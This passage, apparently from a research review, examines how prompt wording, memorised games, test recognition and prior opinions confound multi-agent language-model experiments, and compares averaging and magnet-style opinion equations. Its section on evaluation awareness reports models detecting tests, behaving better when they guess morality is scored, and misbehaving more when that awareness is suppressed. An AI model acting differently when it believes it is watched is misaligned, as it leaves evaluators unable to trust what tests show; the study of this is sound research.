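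Wording can also have a large effect without any interaction. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, asked 82 models to vote for A or B. Anyone who chooses A survives, and anyone who chooses B dies if fewer than half choose B. One prompt began with the guarantee that A is safe. The other included the fact that everyone survives if more than half choose B. The rules are the same, except that the second prompt doesn't cover an exact tie. Each model answered alone, 20 times per prompt. The models chose B in 4.3 per cent of trials with the first wording and 68.8 per cent with the second. Mistral's models went from 0 to 100 per cent, while DeepSeek's went only from 25 to 35. If a group experiment had used the second prompt, the agents might have seemed to have learned to trust one another.

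Leaving out the story and printing only the payoffs doesn't avoid the problem. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) compared realistic scenarios with and without explicit payoffs. Adding the payoffs made 14 models choose the equilibrium 7.7 percentage points more often in the Prisoner's Dilemma and a related game, and the best choice for the group 10.6 points less often. In 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas that contained only payoffs, models chose the equilibrium 91 per cent of the time. A bare payoff table looks most like the toy model, so the toy model may predict behaviour best there, but agents that negotiate for customers will rarely see such a table.

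### Memory of published games

Many of the games in these experiments are famous and are described in language models' training data, so data leakage could explain some of the results. The most detailed dispute over this concerns the naming game, in which agents meet in pairs and try to say the same name.

*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) used the game to test whether language models can settle on a shared convention without direction. The standard group had 24 agents, all running on the same model. At each step, the simulation paired two agents at random and each picked one of ten letters. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. Each agent could see its own last five interactions and the list of letters, which was shuffled each time. The prompt described a game between two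 players and did not mention a group.

Groups running on each of four models came to agree on a single letter. This took about 15 rounds with three of the models and longer with Llama 2. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed, as did groups choosing among all 26 letters.

Some letters won more often than others even when single agents had no preference, an effect Ashery and colleagues call collective bias. For example, they gave Llama 3.1 agents a choice between Q and M. With no history, an agent chose M 50.8 per cent of the time in 10,000 trials, which is consistent with no preference. But the groups favoured M, because agents with a history treated the two letters differently. An agent that had played M when its partner played Q, then Q when its partner played M, chose M next 85 per cent of the time. With the letters reversed, it chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. By the third interaction,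 agents were choosing M about 56 per cent of the time, and each match on M made the next one more likely.

They also tested how hard it is to overturn a convention. After a group had agreed on one letter, they added a committed minority of agents that always used the other. In theoretical models, the share needed to convert everyone is between 10 and 40 per cent, and in an experiment with people it was 25 per cent. With language models, it ranged from 2 per cent for Llama 3 to 67 per cent for Llama 2, depending partly on which letter the group had first agreed on. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents.

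When two agents in the standard naming game choose the same name, they delete every other name from their lists. Barrie and Törnberg (2025) found this rule in the simulation's code. One of the two objections they raised in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* is that the rule tilts the game towards agreement, so it is trivial that agents repeat a successful name.

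They also argued that the models' training data may already cover how such games turn out. They showed the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the set-up resembled anything in social science, what to do after a success, and how the game would end. Most models identified it as a coordination game and advised repeating a successful choice. Fewer, though still many, predicted that everyone would converge. On this view, agents would behave the same way whether they discovered a convention or repeated what was in their training data, so the experiment can't show which happened.

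In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery and colleagues defended the pruning rule as a standard part of the game, and pointed out that it treats all names alike and so can't explain why one letter beats another. On leakage, they noticed that the models had described a game with a single partner. When they asked eight models about this directly, five times each, the models always answered that there was one opponent. With one partner, it makes sense to stick with the first letter that works. But if one pair in a group first matches on Q and another on M, and all four agents stick with their letters, the group can never agree. The groups did agree, so the agents can't simply have been following the models' advice.

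The pruning objection looks weak if the code matches the published description. The agents saw every letter each time, and the language model chose among them. In the tests with Q and M, Llama 3.1 repeated a successful letter 99.4 per cent of the time. A rule that deletes letters from a list in the background can't force that choice on a model that still sees them all. Strangely, the reply omits this argument, which leaves some doubt about what the rule did in practice. Rerunning the experiment without the rule would settle the matter.

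The argument about a single partner holds up well, and simple counting strengthens it. In the same tests, agents that failed to match in their first interaction switched to the other letter 97.3 per cent of the time. Suppose agents always repeat their letter after a match and switch after a mismatch. A matching pair then keeps its letters and a mismatched pair swaps them, so the number of agents using each letter never changes. A group that starts with 12 on Q and 12 on M would stay evenly split. Something else must have brought the groups to agreement, most likely the way the models responded to longer histories.

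But this doesn't rule out leakage. A model could have learned from its training data to copy whatever its recent partners have mostly done, and a group of such agents could well agree on a letter without remembering the naming game. The reply's argument from committed minorities has the same gap. Ashery and colleagues say that agents following a remembered script would have ignored the minority. That is true if the script names a particular letter, but an agent that has learned to switch after failures would also give way to the minority.

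Collective bias is better evidence, since there is no published result showing that M should beat Q. It also shows that a behaviour can be caused by both the interaction and the model. The agents' histories came from their interactions, but the lopsided response to those histories comes from the model. Researchers can measure that response by showing invented histories to a single agent.

The leakage objection matters more for some claims than for others. Ashery and colleagues call a convention emergent if it arises from local interactions without central direction, which can be true regardless of where the agents learned their habits. They also say that they do not treat the models as stand-ins for people. The objection would be much more serious if someone used the experiment as evidence about how people form conventions, because the agents may be repeating what researchers have written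 about people.

Asking a model what it recognises is also a poor test, whichever side does it. A question about theories in social science encourages the model to recall one, even if it would not have done so while playing. Similarly, a prompt about "Player 1" and "Player 2" encourages it to answer that there is one opponent. Barrie and Törnberg suggest inventing a game that no model can have seen, but admit that the game would also have to be worth studying. An easier test is to change a familiar game so that the remembered answer is wrong. For example, the experimenter could keep the naming game's wording but reward agents for choosing *different* letters. Agents that rely on memory would still try to match.

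### Recognition that a test is under way

A model that recognises an experiment may do what it thinks the experimenter expects. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), which its authors revised in September 2026, includes this among six requirements for studies that use language-model agents to learn about human groups. The name comes from their initials:

- **Profile:** the agents differ in background or character.
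- **Interaction:** they respond to what other agents do, and not to summary figures from the researcher.
- **Memory:** they carry information from one round to the next.
- **Minimal control:** the prompt doesn't tell them to show the behaviour under study.
- **Unawareness:** they can't tell what the experiment is about.
- **Realism:** the researcher compares the results with data about people, and not just with another model.

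An audit of 576 studies from 350 papers found that at least 91 per cent broke one or more of the six requirements and only 2.4 per cent met them all. To test unawareness, six leading models were given the original instructions and asked what the study was about. They were right in 65 per cent of cases. The figure was about 84 per cent for games and social dilemmas and about 91 per cent for public goods and shared resources, so the experiments closest to toy models are also the easiest to recognise.

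In an earlier pilot with older models, the overall figure was 51 per cent. *The PIMMUR Principles* attributes the rise to more capable models. This is plausible, but the pilot covered only 39 papers, so the choice of studies may explain some of the rise.

The six models also classified 51 per cent of the prompts as steering agents towards the expected result. This figure is much less certain, because the individual models' estimates ranged from 27 to 72 per cent and their classifications agreed only moderately with those of human judges.

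The researchers then re-ran five published experiments. In one, on the spread of fake news, the original prompt told agents to show confirmation bias, the tendency to believe what fits one's existing views. Without that instruction, the share of agents who believed the news fell from 56 to 33 per cent, so the original result partly reflected whether agents follow instructions. But in an experiment on how social networks grow, a few agents still collected most of the friends after the researchers hid the friend counts and made the agents talk to one another instead.

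Another experiment tested social balance theory, which predicts that groups of three avoid certain patterns, such as one person being friends with two people who are enemies of each other. With the original prompt, 61 per cent of the groups were balanced. When agents had to work out one another's loyalties from conversation, only 34 per cent were. Adding conversation alone made almost no difference, while hiding the theory lowered the figure by 26 points. This is the best evidence in the audit that recognising an experiment changes how models behave, and not just that they can name it when asked.

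The finding would be easier to interpret with a baseline. If every pair shares one relationship, friendly or hostile, and a coin flip decides which, five of the eight possible patterns (62.5 per cent) count as balanced, so even the original 61 per cent would show no tendency towards balance. If each agent instead forms its own view of the other two, and balance requires both members of a pair to agree, coin flips produce balance only 8 per cent of the time, and both results would be far above chance.

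*The PIMMUR Principles* rightly exempts studies that examine machine groups for their own sake. A company may well run fifty identical agents, and giving each one a different background would then make a test less realistic. But whether agents recognise that they are in an experiment still matters for predicting what they will do outside the laboratory, where there may be no experiment.

A model may also detect that it is being tested without identifying what the test is for. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for signs of this inside six models whose internal workings are open to researchers. They compared each model's internal activity on prompts that mentioned a real user with its activity on prompts that mentioned an evaluator, and used the difference to rank new prompts by how test-like they were. In every model, at the layer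 where the method worked best, it ranked a random test question as more test-like than a random message from a real user more than 70 per cent of the time (chance would be 50 per cent). The signal may partly reflect differences in style between test questions and users' messages.

At least 94 per cent of each model's answers gave no sign of awareness of being tested, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers would. Reading transcripts is therefore not enough to rule out such awareness. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise treats stated awareness as a lower bound on actual awareness. The problem may also grow, since *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models detect tests better. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a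 leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

A model's awareness that it is being tested matters only if it changes the model's behaviour, and some evidence suggests it can. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* describes an experiment in which Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress this awareness. In some cases, the model then became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to elicit it.

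Telling a model how it will be scored can also change its behaviour a great deal. In *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026), models drove simulated tractors and chose between running over animals and using a little fuel to avoid them. When the prompt asked for moral behaviour and said that it would count towards the score, five of the six models that reason before answering killed under 6 per cent of the animals. Without those instructions, all six killed more than 84 per cent. Adding four lines about how the tractor works raised Claude Sonnet 5's kill rate from 3 to 18 per cent, although the prompt still asked for moral behaviour. A model that guesses what an experimenter is scoring might change its behaviour in a similar way.

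### Opinions held before the interaction

Agents may agree after a discussion because they influenced one another, or because they all run on a model that already favoured the answer. Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, proposed a simple test to distinguish these. The experimenter gives the agents starting opinions between 0 and 100, lets them interact, and records the group's average before and after. The experimenter then repeats this with different starting averages and fits a straight line that predicts the final average from the starting one.

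If the agents only average one another's opinions, the group's mean shouldn't change. Groups that start at 20, 50 and 80 end at about 20, 50 and 80, and the line has a slope of 1. If the model's own opinion takes over, all three groups end in the same place and the slope is 0. Yang writes this as

final mean = (1 − *κ*) × initial mean + *κ* × *p*,

where *p* is the opinion that the model gives when asked alone, and *κ* is the weight of that opinion in the final result. The slope is 1 − *κ*. The average shift from start to finish, which Yang calls the bias, is *κ* times the gap between *p* and the initial mean. In Yang's derivation, *κ* depends on the pull of the model's own opinion and on how strongly the agents influence one another.

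Claude Opus 4.8's groups on the claim that the Earth is flat are an example. The slope was −0.07, so *κ* was about 1. The model's own rating was about 2 and the groups' average starting point was about 48, so the formula predicts a shift of −46, and Yang measured −46.2.

Yang ran the test with four models on six claims, five times each. The table gives the bias in points. The first row covers four claims that Yang treats as debatable, about remote work, social media, nuclear power and genetically modified food.

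| Claim | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debatable claims | −0.2 to +1.0 | −1.0 to +1.5 | +0.3 to +0.6 | −0.3 to 0.0 |
| Vaccines are harmful | −6.5 | −28.3 | −26.6 | −0.4 |
| The Earth is flat | −18.4 | −46.2 | −46.1 | −0.2 |

On debatable claims, the slopes were close to 1 and the groups stayed near their starting averages. On the two settled claims, Claude and GPT-5.5 moved strongly towards the truth whatever the starting point, while Gemini averaged, even on the shape of the Earth. DeepSeek was in between. Yang says it averaged on vaccines, but its 6.5-point shift is too large to be chance, so "mostly averaged" would be more accurate.

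The scale could distort these results, because opinions about a false claim end up near 0 and can't go any lower. Yang therefore also used facts with answers in the middle of the scale, such as the percentage of the Earth's surface covered by water (about 71). Groups that started at 15 would have to rise to reach 71, and groups that started at 90 would have to fall. Qwen 3.7 Max's groups did both, with a slope of 0.00. GPT-5.5 and Claude had slopes of 0.10 and 0.07, and DeepSeek and Gemini both had 1.01. For the percentage of water in the human body, GPT-5.5 and Claude each had a slope of 0.72, which suggests a mixture of averaging and prior knowledge.

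Yang used these results to reinterpret a 2023 study by Chuang and colleagues, which found that networks of language-model agents tend to reach an accurate consensus. Chuang and colleagues attributed this to a built-in bias towards accuracy. According to Yang, that explanation merges two processes: averaging on debatable claims and the model's own opinion on settled facts. The balance between them also depends on the model. This is a good reason to doubt that language models in general share such a bias. But Yang tested models from 2026, so the results can't show which process occurred in the original groups.

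The slope is also exactly 1 if agents ignore one another and never change their minds, because the final mean then equals the initial mean. A slope near 1 therefore suggests averaging only if the agents' opinions move closer together. A slope near 0 is easier to check, because the experimenter can have the same agents reconsider the question for the same number of rounds without seeing anyone else's opinion. If they reach the same opinions as they did with discussion, the discussion wasn't needed. Yang's groups were also small, mostly six to ten agents, and the tests on numerical facts ran only three times each.

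In games, a default willingness to cooperate is the equivalent of a prior opinion. One way to detect it is to keep changing partners, so that no player can build up trust or punish a defector. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared models with data on people, who cooperated 56.1 per cent of the time with a fixed partner but only 28.5 per cent when partners kept changing. Several models kept cooperating even when partners changed, so their cooperation with a fixed partner is weak evidence of reciprocity, even where their overall rate is similar to the human one. The comparison used only one human data set and one set of payoffs.

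### Controls

| Rival explanation | What to change | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the prompt | Use several equivalent wordings, with both scripted and language-model partners | Behaviour changes with the wording even when the partner's moves are the same |
| Memory of published games | Alter the rules so that the published answer is wrong | Agents still give the published answer |
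| Recognition of a test | Disguise the experiment, and check with a separate copy of the model that the disguise works | Behaviour differs between the open and disguised versions |
| Prior opinions | Vary the starting opinions, and run the same agents alone | Every group ends in the same place, and so do agents on their own |
| Default cooperation | Change partners every round | Cooperation stays as high as with a fixed partner |

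## Can a simple equation predict what a group of agents will come to believe?

Researchers have mostly tried two kinds of equation. One makes each agent's next opinion an average of the opinions around it. The other comes from the physics of magnets and gives the chance that an agent will hold one of two opinions, based on its own leaning and pressure from its neighbours. With language-model agents, averaging can predict the next step fairly well but often gets the final opinion wrong. The magnet equation is good at predicting which agents will change their minds in the next round, but less accurate over a whole discussion.

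Both kinds are older than language models. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) traces physicists' work on opinions back to the 1970s and notes that the traditional models have largely left out opinions in the form of long texts. Language-model agents try to persuade one another in text, so they are hard to model with either equation.

### Averaging

In the model that Morris DeGroot published in 1974, every agent replaces its opinion with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' opinions. For a whole group, this is

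*x*(*t*+1) = *Wx*(*t*),

where *x*(*t*) lists the opinions in round *t* and *W* is a table of weights. Each row of *W* shows how much weight one agent gives to everyone's opinion, including its own. No weight is negative, and each row adds up to 1.

Suppose three agents each estimate the probability that a claim is true. A starts at 0.9, B at 0.3 and C at 0. B talks to both others, but A and C don't talk to each other. Each agent gives each neighbour's estimate a weight of one third and its own estimate the remaining weight.

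| Agent | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| B | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| C | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

The gap between A and C shrinks by a third each round, and all three agents approach 0.4, their starting average. If A and C also talked to each other, turning the chain into a triangle, all three would reach 0.4 after one round. The network therefore affects how fast the group agrees, but not the value it agrees on. Algebraic connectivity, a standard measure of how well a network is connected, is 1 for the chain and 3 for the triangle.

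The average stays at 0.4 because the weights are balanced, meaning that each agent's opinion also gets a total weight of 1 from the group. If B stopped listening while A and C still listened to B, all three would end up at B's 0.3 and lose the benefit of pooling what they know. If the agents' starting errors are independent and have variance *s*², *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) gives the variance of the group's final error as *s*² times the sum of the squared final weights. That is *s*²/3 if all three count equally and *s*² if only B counts.

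The balanced version makes three assumptions that experimenters can test. First, an agent's new opinion lies within the range of the opinions it has just seen, including its own. Second, the group's average stays the same. Third, the wording of a message makes no difference, because the weights depend only on who is connected to whom. *BOUNDARY_SYNC* (2026) adds that averaging models assume a lasting internal opinion, whereas its data suggest that language-model agents respond only to the current prompt.

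Tests of the whole equation have given conflicting results. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), agents based on Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek V3 followed it closely, while agents based on Mistral Large fitted it worst. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026), researchers told agents to give their own opinion either 60 or 80 per cent of the weight. The agents came to agree, but the averaging model was right only 32 per cent of the time about whether their final opinions were for, neutral or against. Random guessing would have been right 33 per cent of the time.

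### One exchange at a time

*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) tested the three assumptions separately by measuring how a language model revises a single opinion. The eight models had between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026. Each model read a chat in which it appeared to have already stated its confidence in a claim, such as 35 per cent. A message then gave another participant's confidence, and the model updated its own.

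Dhayalkar combined seven starting opinions with seven peer opinions, four wordings and 45 claims. Fifteen of the claims were true, fifteen were popular myths and fifteen had no settled answer. As a control, Dhayalkar also asked each model to reconsider without showing it a peer's opinion. This gave 9,135 measurements per model, or 73,080 in total. To avoid random noise, Dhayalkar calculated each model's average answer from the probabilities it assigned to the possible numbers.

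The weight that an agent gives its peer is

(new opinion − old opinion) / (peer's opinion − old opinion).

An agent that holds an opinion of 0.2, hears a peer's opinion of 0.8 and moves to 0.5 has given its peer a weight of 0.5. Averaging requires a weight between 0 and 1. A weight above 1 means the agent moved past its peer's opinion, and a negative weight means it moved away from it. If the agents were averaging, every figure in this table would be zero.

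| Model | Updates that leave the range | Those that also go against the model's own drift | Updates that move away from the peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 68.3% | 38.0% | 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 46.9% | 10.2% | 18.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 22.3% | 8.5% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.1% | 12.7% | 21.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34.0% | 8.0% | 13.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.0% | 4.9% | 24.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.4% | 3.7% | 14.3% |
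| Mistral 7B | 35.2% | 8.5% | 4.7% |

Models often change their answer when they merely reconsider, so the middle column uses the control condition to account for this drift. It counts an update only if it left the range in the direction opposite to the drift. The shares fall from 22–68 per cent to 4–38 per cent, and none is above 13 per cent without the smallest model.

An agent can leave the range without making a mistake. In one seventh of the combinations, the peer repeated the agent's number, so the range was a single point and almost any change would put the agent outside it. An agent may also have good reason to become more confident when a peer agrees. If two people start at even odds and each sees independent evidence that makes them 80 per cent sure, they should be about 94 per cent sure once they pool that evidence.

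Dhayalkar describes the moves away from the peer as active repulsion, but gives no figures for them that allow for drift. Some of these moves may come from drift instead. Suppose an agent at 0.5 would fall to 0.3 if it reconsidered alone, but falls only to 0.4 after hearing a peer at 0.8. The formula gives a weight of −0.33, although the peer left the agent's opinion higher than it would have been. Plain averaging can't produce this step, so the equation still fails, but averaging with an added drift could produce it.

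The other two assumptions failed as well. If an agent at 0.2 hears 0.8 and an agent at 0.8 hears 0.2, their average should stay at 0.5. In such exchanges, the average moved by 0.07 for Qwen2.5 3B and by 0.25 for the 0.5B model, with the others in between. The two smallest models drifted up about as much on false claims as on true ones, which suggests they were just agreeing. Llama 3.1 8B drifted up by 0.19 on true claims and down by 0.09 on false ones.

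Dhayalkar tested the effect of wording by applying the measured responses to large simulated groups and changing only the phrasing of the messages. Groups based on Qwen2.5 3B ended at an average of 0.30 when the messages sounded certain and 0.61 when they sounded unsure.

### Right steps, wrong destination

Dhayalkar also ran 640 groups of 12 real agents for eight rounds, then replayed the same encounters with an averaging rule that gave the agent and its peer equal weight. When predicting one round ahead, the averaging rule's errors were 1.28 to 4.05 times as large as those of a rule based on each model's measured responses. The comparison puts averaging at a disadvantage because it had no fitted parameters, and Dhayalkar still judged its one-round predictions reasonable. But the averaging rule got the final opinions wrong. When Qwen2.5 3B agents discussed a false claim, they became more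 doubtful, while the averaging rule moved the group back towards its starting average.

Small errors in the same direction can cause this. A group might start at an average of 0.6 and drift down by 0.02 a round while its members average their opinions. In any one round, an averaging model is off by only 0.02, which is hard to notice when agents disagree by 0.3 or more. After twenty rounds the group's average is 0.2, but the model still predicts 0.6. Fitting the weights better wouldn't help, because every balanced set of weights keeps the average at 0.6.

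If a group's confidence in a false claim drifts upwards, its members can talk one another into believing it. This happened in simulated groups based on four of the eight models. With Qwen2.5 7B it happened in 83 per cent of runs, and real groups of 12 ended with an average confidence of 0.73. However, the group tests used only two of the fifteen myths: that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and that people use only 10 per cent of their brains. Across all fifteen, Qwen2.5 7B's confidence drifted slightly downwards in single exchanges, so its groups might well reject many of the others.

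Drift also need not continue until everyone is certain. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, added a pull towards a fixed opinion, so that an agent's next opinion is

An agent's next opinion is (1 − *s* − *k*) × (weighted average of its own and its neighbours' opinions) + *s* × (its starting opinion) + *k* × *b*.

Here *b* is the opinion the language model tends towards on the topic, *k* is the strength of that pull, and *s* is the agent's stubbornness about its starting opinion. Yang's test of whether a model's prior opinion takes over a discussion uses the same idea, but compares only the start and end of the discussion.

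Probine and colleagues had groups of 30 agents exchange posts about climate change, vaccines or gun control. The agents ran on Llama 3.1, Qwen3 or Gemma 3, and a separate program scored each post from −1 (against) to 1 (for). The researchers fitted several versions of the equation to some runs and tested them on others. Including *b* reduced the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88 per cent. It helped in every case except Gemma on climate change, where plain averaging was already accurate. Adding stubbornness to the equation made almost no difference, nor did giving more weight to like-minded neighbours. For several combinations of model and topic, one of the best predictors left out interaction and had each agent move towards *b* on its own.

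The fitted numbers help to explain why. Of all the combinations of model and topic, Gemma on gun control put the most weight on neighbours, at 0.16. Its weight on *b* was 0.17, and *b* itself was 0.40. Talking to neighbours brings the agents' opinions closer together but does little to hold the average in place, so the average moves about 17 per cent of the remaining distance to 0.40 at each step, wherever it started. Llama agents gave their neighbours a weight of only 0.004 on the same topic. By the fitted equation, a Llama group that starts at −0.5 should end near 0.69, and one that starts at +0.5 should end near 0.81.

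Probine and colleagues warn that *b* may also reflect the prompts and the program that scored the posts, so it isn't simply the model's belief. They also tested each combination on only eight new sets of starting opinions. But starting opinions hardly mattered, even though the agents were reminded of their assigned stance before every post, which should have made them matter more.

### A rule from the physics of magnets

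In the Ising model of a magnet, each atom points up or down and tends to line up with its neighbours, while heat makes it flip at random. El and colleagues replaced the atoms with agents that choose between two answers to a question. Agent *i*'s opinion, *sᵢ*, is +1 or −1. The tie between agents *i* and *j*, *Jᵢⱼ*, is +1 if it is friendly, −1 if it is unfriendly and 0 if they aren't connected. The prompt groups incoming messages by tie, separating sources the agent tends to agree with from those it tends to disagree with.

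The rule starts from the total social pressure in the group,

*E* = −½ Σᵢ Σⱼ *Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ* − Σᵢ *gᵢsᵢ*,

where *gᵢ* is agent *i*'s own leaning. The pressure is lower when friends agree, when unfriendly neighbours disagree, and when agents hold the opinion they lean towards. The half is there because the double sum counts each pair twice.

Now hold everyone's opinion fixed except agent *i*'s. The only part of *E* that can change is −*sᵢfᵢ*, where

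*fᵢ* = Σⱼ *Jᵢⱼsⱼ* + *gᵢ*.

Switching from −1 to +1 therefore lowers the pressure by 2*fᵢ*. Agents don't always choose the opinion with less pressure, so the model makes the odds of +1 over −1 equal to e^(2*βfᵢ*), where a higher *β* means less randomness. Turning the odds into a probability, and absorbing the constants into *β* and *gᵢ*, gives

P(*sᵢ* = +1) = 1/(1 + e^(−*hᵢ*)), with *hᵢ* = *β* Σⱼ *Jᵢⱼsⱼ* + *gᵢ*.

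This is a logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. It has the same form as the quantal response model of games, with relief from social pressure in place of a payoff.

For example, an agent with no leaning and a *β* of 1 might have two friendly neighbours and one unfriendly neighbour, all holding +1. The pressure is 2 − 1 = 1, so the agent chooses +1 with a probability of 73 per cent. If the unfriendly neighbour switches to −1, the pressure rises to 3 and the probability to 95 per cent.

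El and colleagues compared this rule with 9,600 groups of 32 agents, each run for eight rounds. The groups covered four language models, 40 maths problems, 20 political statements and ten networks, with four runs of each combination. In the maths groups, each agent had seen the worked solution to a different problem. In the political groups, each agent had a profile based on a real person. The researchers estimated an agent's leaning from its profile and the question, and estimated *β* from the way agents changed their minds.

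With a single *β*, the rule did little better than chance in several cases. It assumes that an unfriendly neighbour pushes an agent away exactly as hard as a friendly one pulls it closer, and the agents did not behave like that. So El and colleagues let the two strengths differ. (They write the new rule with three coefficients, one of them for the mere existence of a tie, but these amount to one strength for each kind of neighbour.)

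The pull from friendly neighbours ranged from 0.99 to 3.03, and the pull from unfriendly neighbours ranged from −0.47 to +0.73. The unfriendly pull was positive in six of the eight combinations of model and question type, so agents usually moved *towards* sources that the prompt said they tended to disagree with, though less strongly than towards friendly ones. For Gemma on maths, the strengths were 1.25 for friendly neighbours and 0.73 for unfriendly ones. With those strengths, if one neighbour of each kind holds +1, an agent with no leaning has an 88 per cent chance of choosing +1 under the new rule, compared with 50 per cent under the single-strength rule, where the two pulls cancel out.

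### How well the magnet rule predicts

The table shows balanced accuracy on new questions and new random networks. The first number in each cell is for predicting one round ahead, where copying every agent's current opinion scores 50. The second is for predicting all eight rounds from the opening opinions, where copying those opinions scores between 53 and 65.

| Model and questions | Group average only (mean-field) | Network, one strength | Network, separate strengths |
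|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, political | 59 / 57 | 76 / 67 | 86 / 77 |
| Gemma 3n E4B, political | 68 / 66 | 61 / 60 | 75 / 67 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, political | 66 / 66 | 60 / 54 | 79 / 69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, political | 54 / 57 | 52 / 48 | 81 / 70 |
| GPT-4o-mini, maths | 65 / 56 | 68 / 60 | 85 / 66 |
| Gemma 3n E4B, maths | 73 / 68 | 60 / 59 | 81 / 68 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, maths | 73 / 61 | 50 / 48 | 85 / 64 |
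| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 65 / 61 | 51 / 50 | 76 / 61 |

With separate strengths, the rule scores 75 to 86 when predicting one round ahead and 61 to 77 when predicting whole runs. It clearly beats the mean-field rule for every model one round ahead, but much of that advantage disappears over whole runs. For Gemma and Llama on maths, using the network adds less than half a point. The single-strength rule does best with GPT-4o-mini on political statements, the only case where unfriendly neighbours clearly pushed agents away.

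The rule also worked on kinds of network that El and colleagues had not used to fit it. They tested GPT-4o-mini on random networks, specially constructed "low-rank" networks, and square and triangular grids. The version with separate strengths was best in 15 of 16 comparisons, scoring 85 to 98 when predicting one round ahead and 60 to 89 over whole runs. On the grids, which contain only friendly ties, the single-strength rule did nearly as well. On maths questions, the single-strength rule scored 93 and the separate-strength rule 95 on the square grid, while on random networks they scored 68 and 85. This supports the idea that the simpler rule's errors came from unfriendly ties.

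El and colleagues also tested the rule on one group of 64 agents built on newer models, half on GPT-5.6 Sol and half on DeepSeek V4 Flash. One round ahead, the rule scored 82 on political statements and 80 on maths. Over whole runs it scored 70 and 67, but the mean-field rule did better on maths, at 71. They fitted the rule afresh to this group and tested it on the same network, so the result suggests that the form of the equation suits newer models, but doesn't show whether numbers measured on old models can be used to predict new ones.

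As in Dhayalkar's experiments, the average opinion changed. On political statements, groups based on three of the four models shifted to the right. With Gemma, the share of groups that leaned right rose from 75 to 96 per cent. On maths, groups tended to move towards the correct answer. El and colleagues found that, in all four models, friendly neighbours had more influence when their current answer was correct than when it was wrong (3.2 against 2.9 for GPT-4o-mini). Perhaps messages in favour of the correct answer contain better arguments. The rule can't be used to test this, because it includes only which side a neighbour is on, not what the neighbour wrote.

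### Replacing the neighbours with an average

In the mean-field version of the magnet rule, *m* is the group's average opinion, between −1 and +1. If all agents have the same leaning *h*, then

*m*(*t*+1) = tanh[*β*(*Jm*(*t*) + *h*)],

where *J* is now the overall strength of conformity. The function tanh appears because an agent's expected opinion is the probability of +1 minus the probability of −1.

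With no leaning, the model has a threshold at *βJ* = 1. Suppose 60 per cent of a large group holds +1, so that *m* is 0.2. If *βJ* is 0.5, *m* falls to 0.10 and then 0.05, and the group approaches an even split. If *βJ* is 2, *m* rises to 0.38, 0.64 and 0.86, and settles when about 98 per cent of the group agrees. When *βJ* is above 1, a small leaning is enough to decide which side wins.

In *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Okawa (2026) tested this on language models choosing between two neutral symbols, such as O and I. The agents saw one another's choices and then chose again. Okawa gave them a slight preference for one symbol and varied the model's temperature setting, treating it as the randomness in the equation. Even a weak preference led to near-unanimity at low temperatures, but not at high ones. The change was gradual, as the theory predicts for small groups.

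Low temperatures could produce much of this agreement without any conformity. If *J* is zero, the average opinion is tanh(*βh*). For agents with a leaning of 0.2, that is 0.20 when *β* is 1 and 0.96 when *β* is 10, because each agent chooses its favourite more reliably at lower temperatures. When Okawa fitted the equation to a task about gender stereotypes, the GPT models had negative conformity, so imitation can't explain their agreement under this equation. The better evidence for conformity is that agreement weakened when each agent saw fewer of the others.

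El and colleagues looked for a similar threshold by adding randomness to their fitted rule and running it for 500 steps. For every model and type of question, the fitted rule was on the side where groups settle into firm opinions. This fits the behavior of the real agents, whose opinions became firmer over the eight rounds. But the researchers varied the randomness only in the equation, so the threshold is still an untested prediction about the real groups.

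### Does it matter who talks to whom?

The two main studies seem to contradict each other on whether the network matters. Dhayalkar simulated groups of 10,000 agents on 27 networks and found that connectivity and the number of neighbours explained none of the variation in the final average. In the real groups of 12, changing the shape of the network moved the final confidence in false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the language model moved it by up to 0.82. Yet El and colleagues made much better predictions one round ahead when they knew the network.

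One reason is that ties carried more information in the second study. Dhayalkar did not distinguish between friendly and unfriendly neighbours. In El and colleagues' random networks, the prompt labelled every neighbour as friendly or unfriendly, and the mean-field rule ignores both the labels and the connections. The labels probably don't explain the whole difference, though. On the square grid, where all ties are friendly, the rule that used the network scored 95 on maths and the mean-field rule scored 71. Part of that gap may arise because the researchers fitted the mean-field rule to networks with unfriendly ties.

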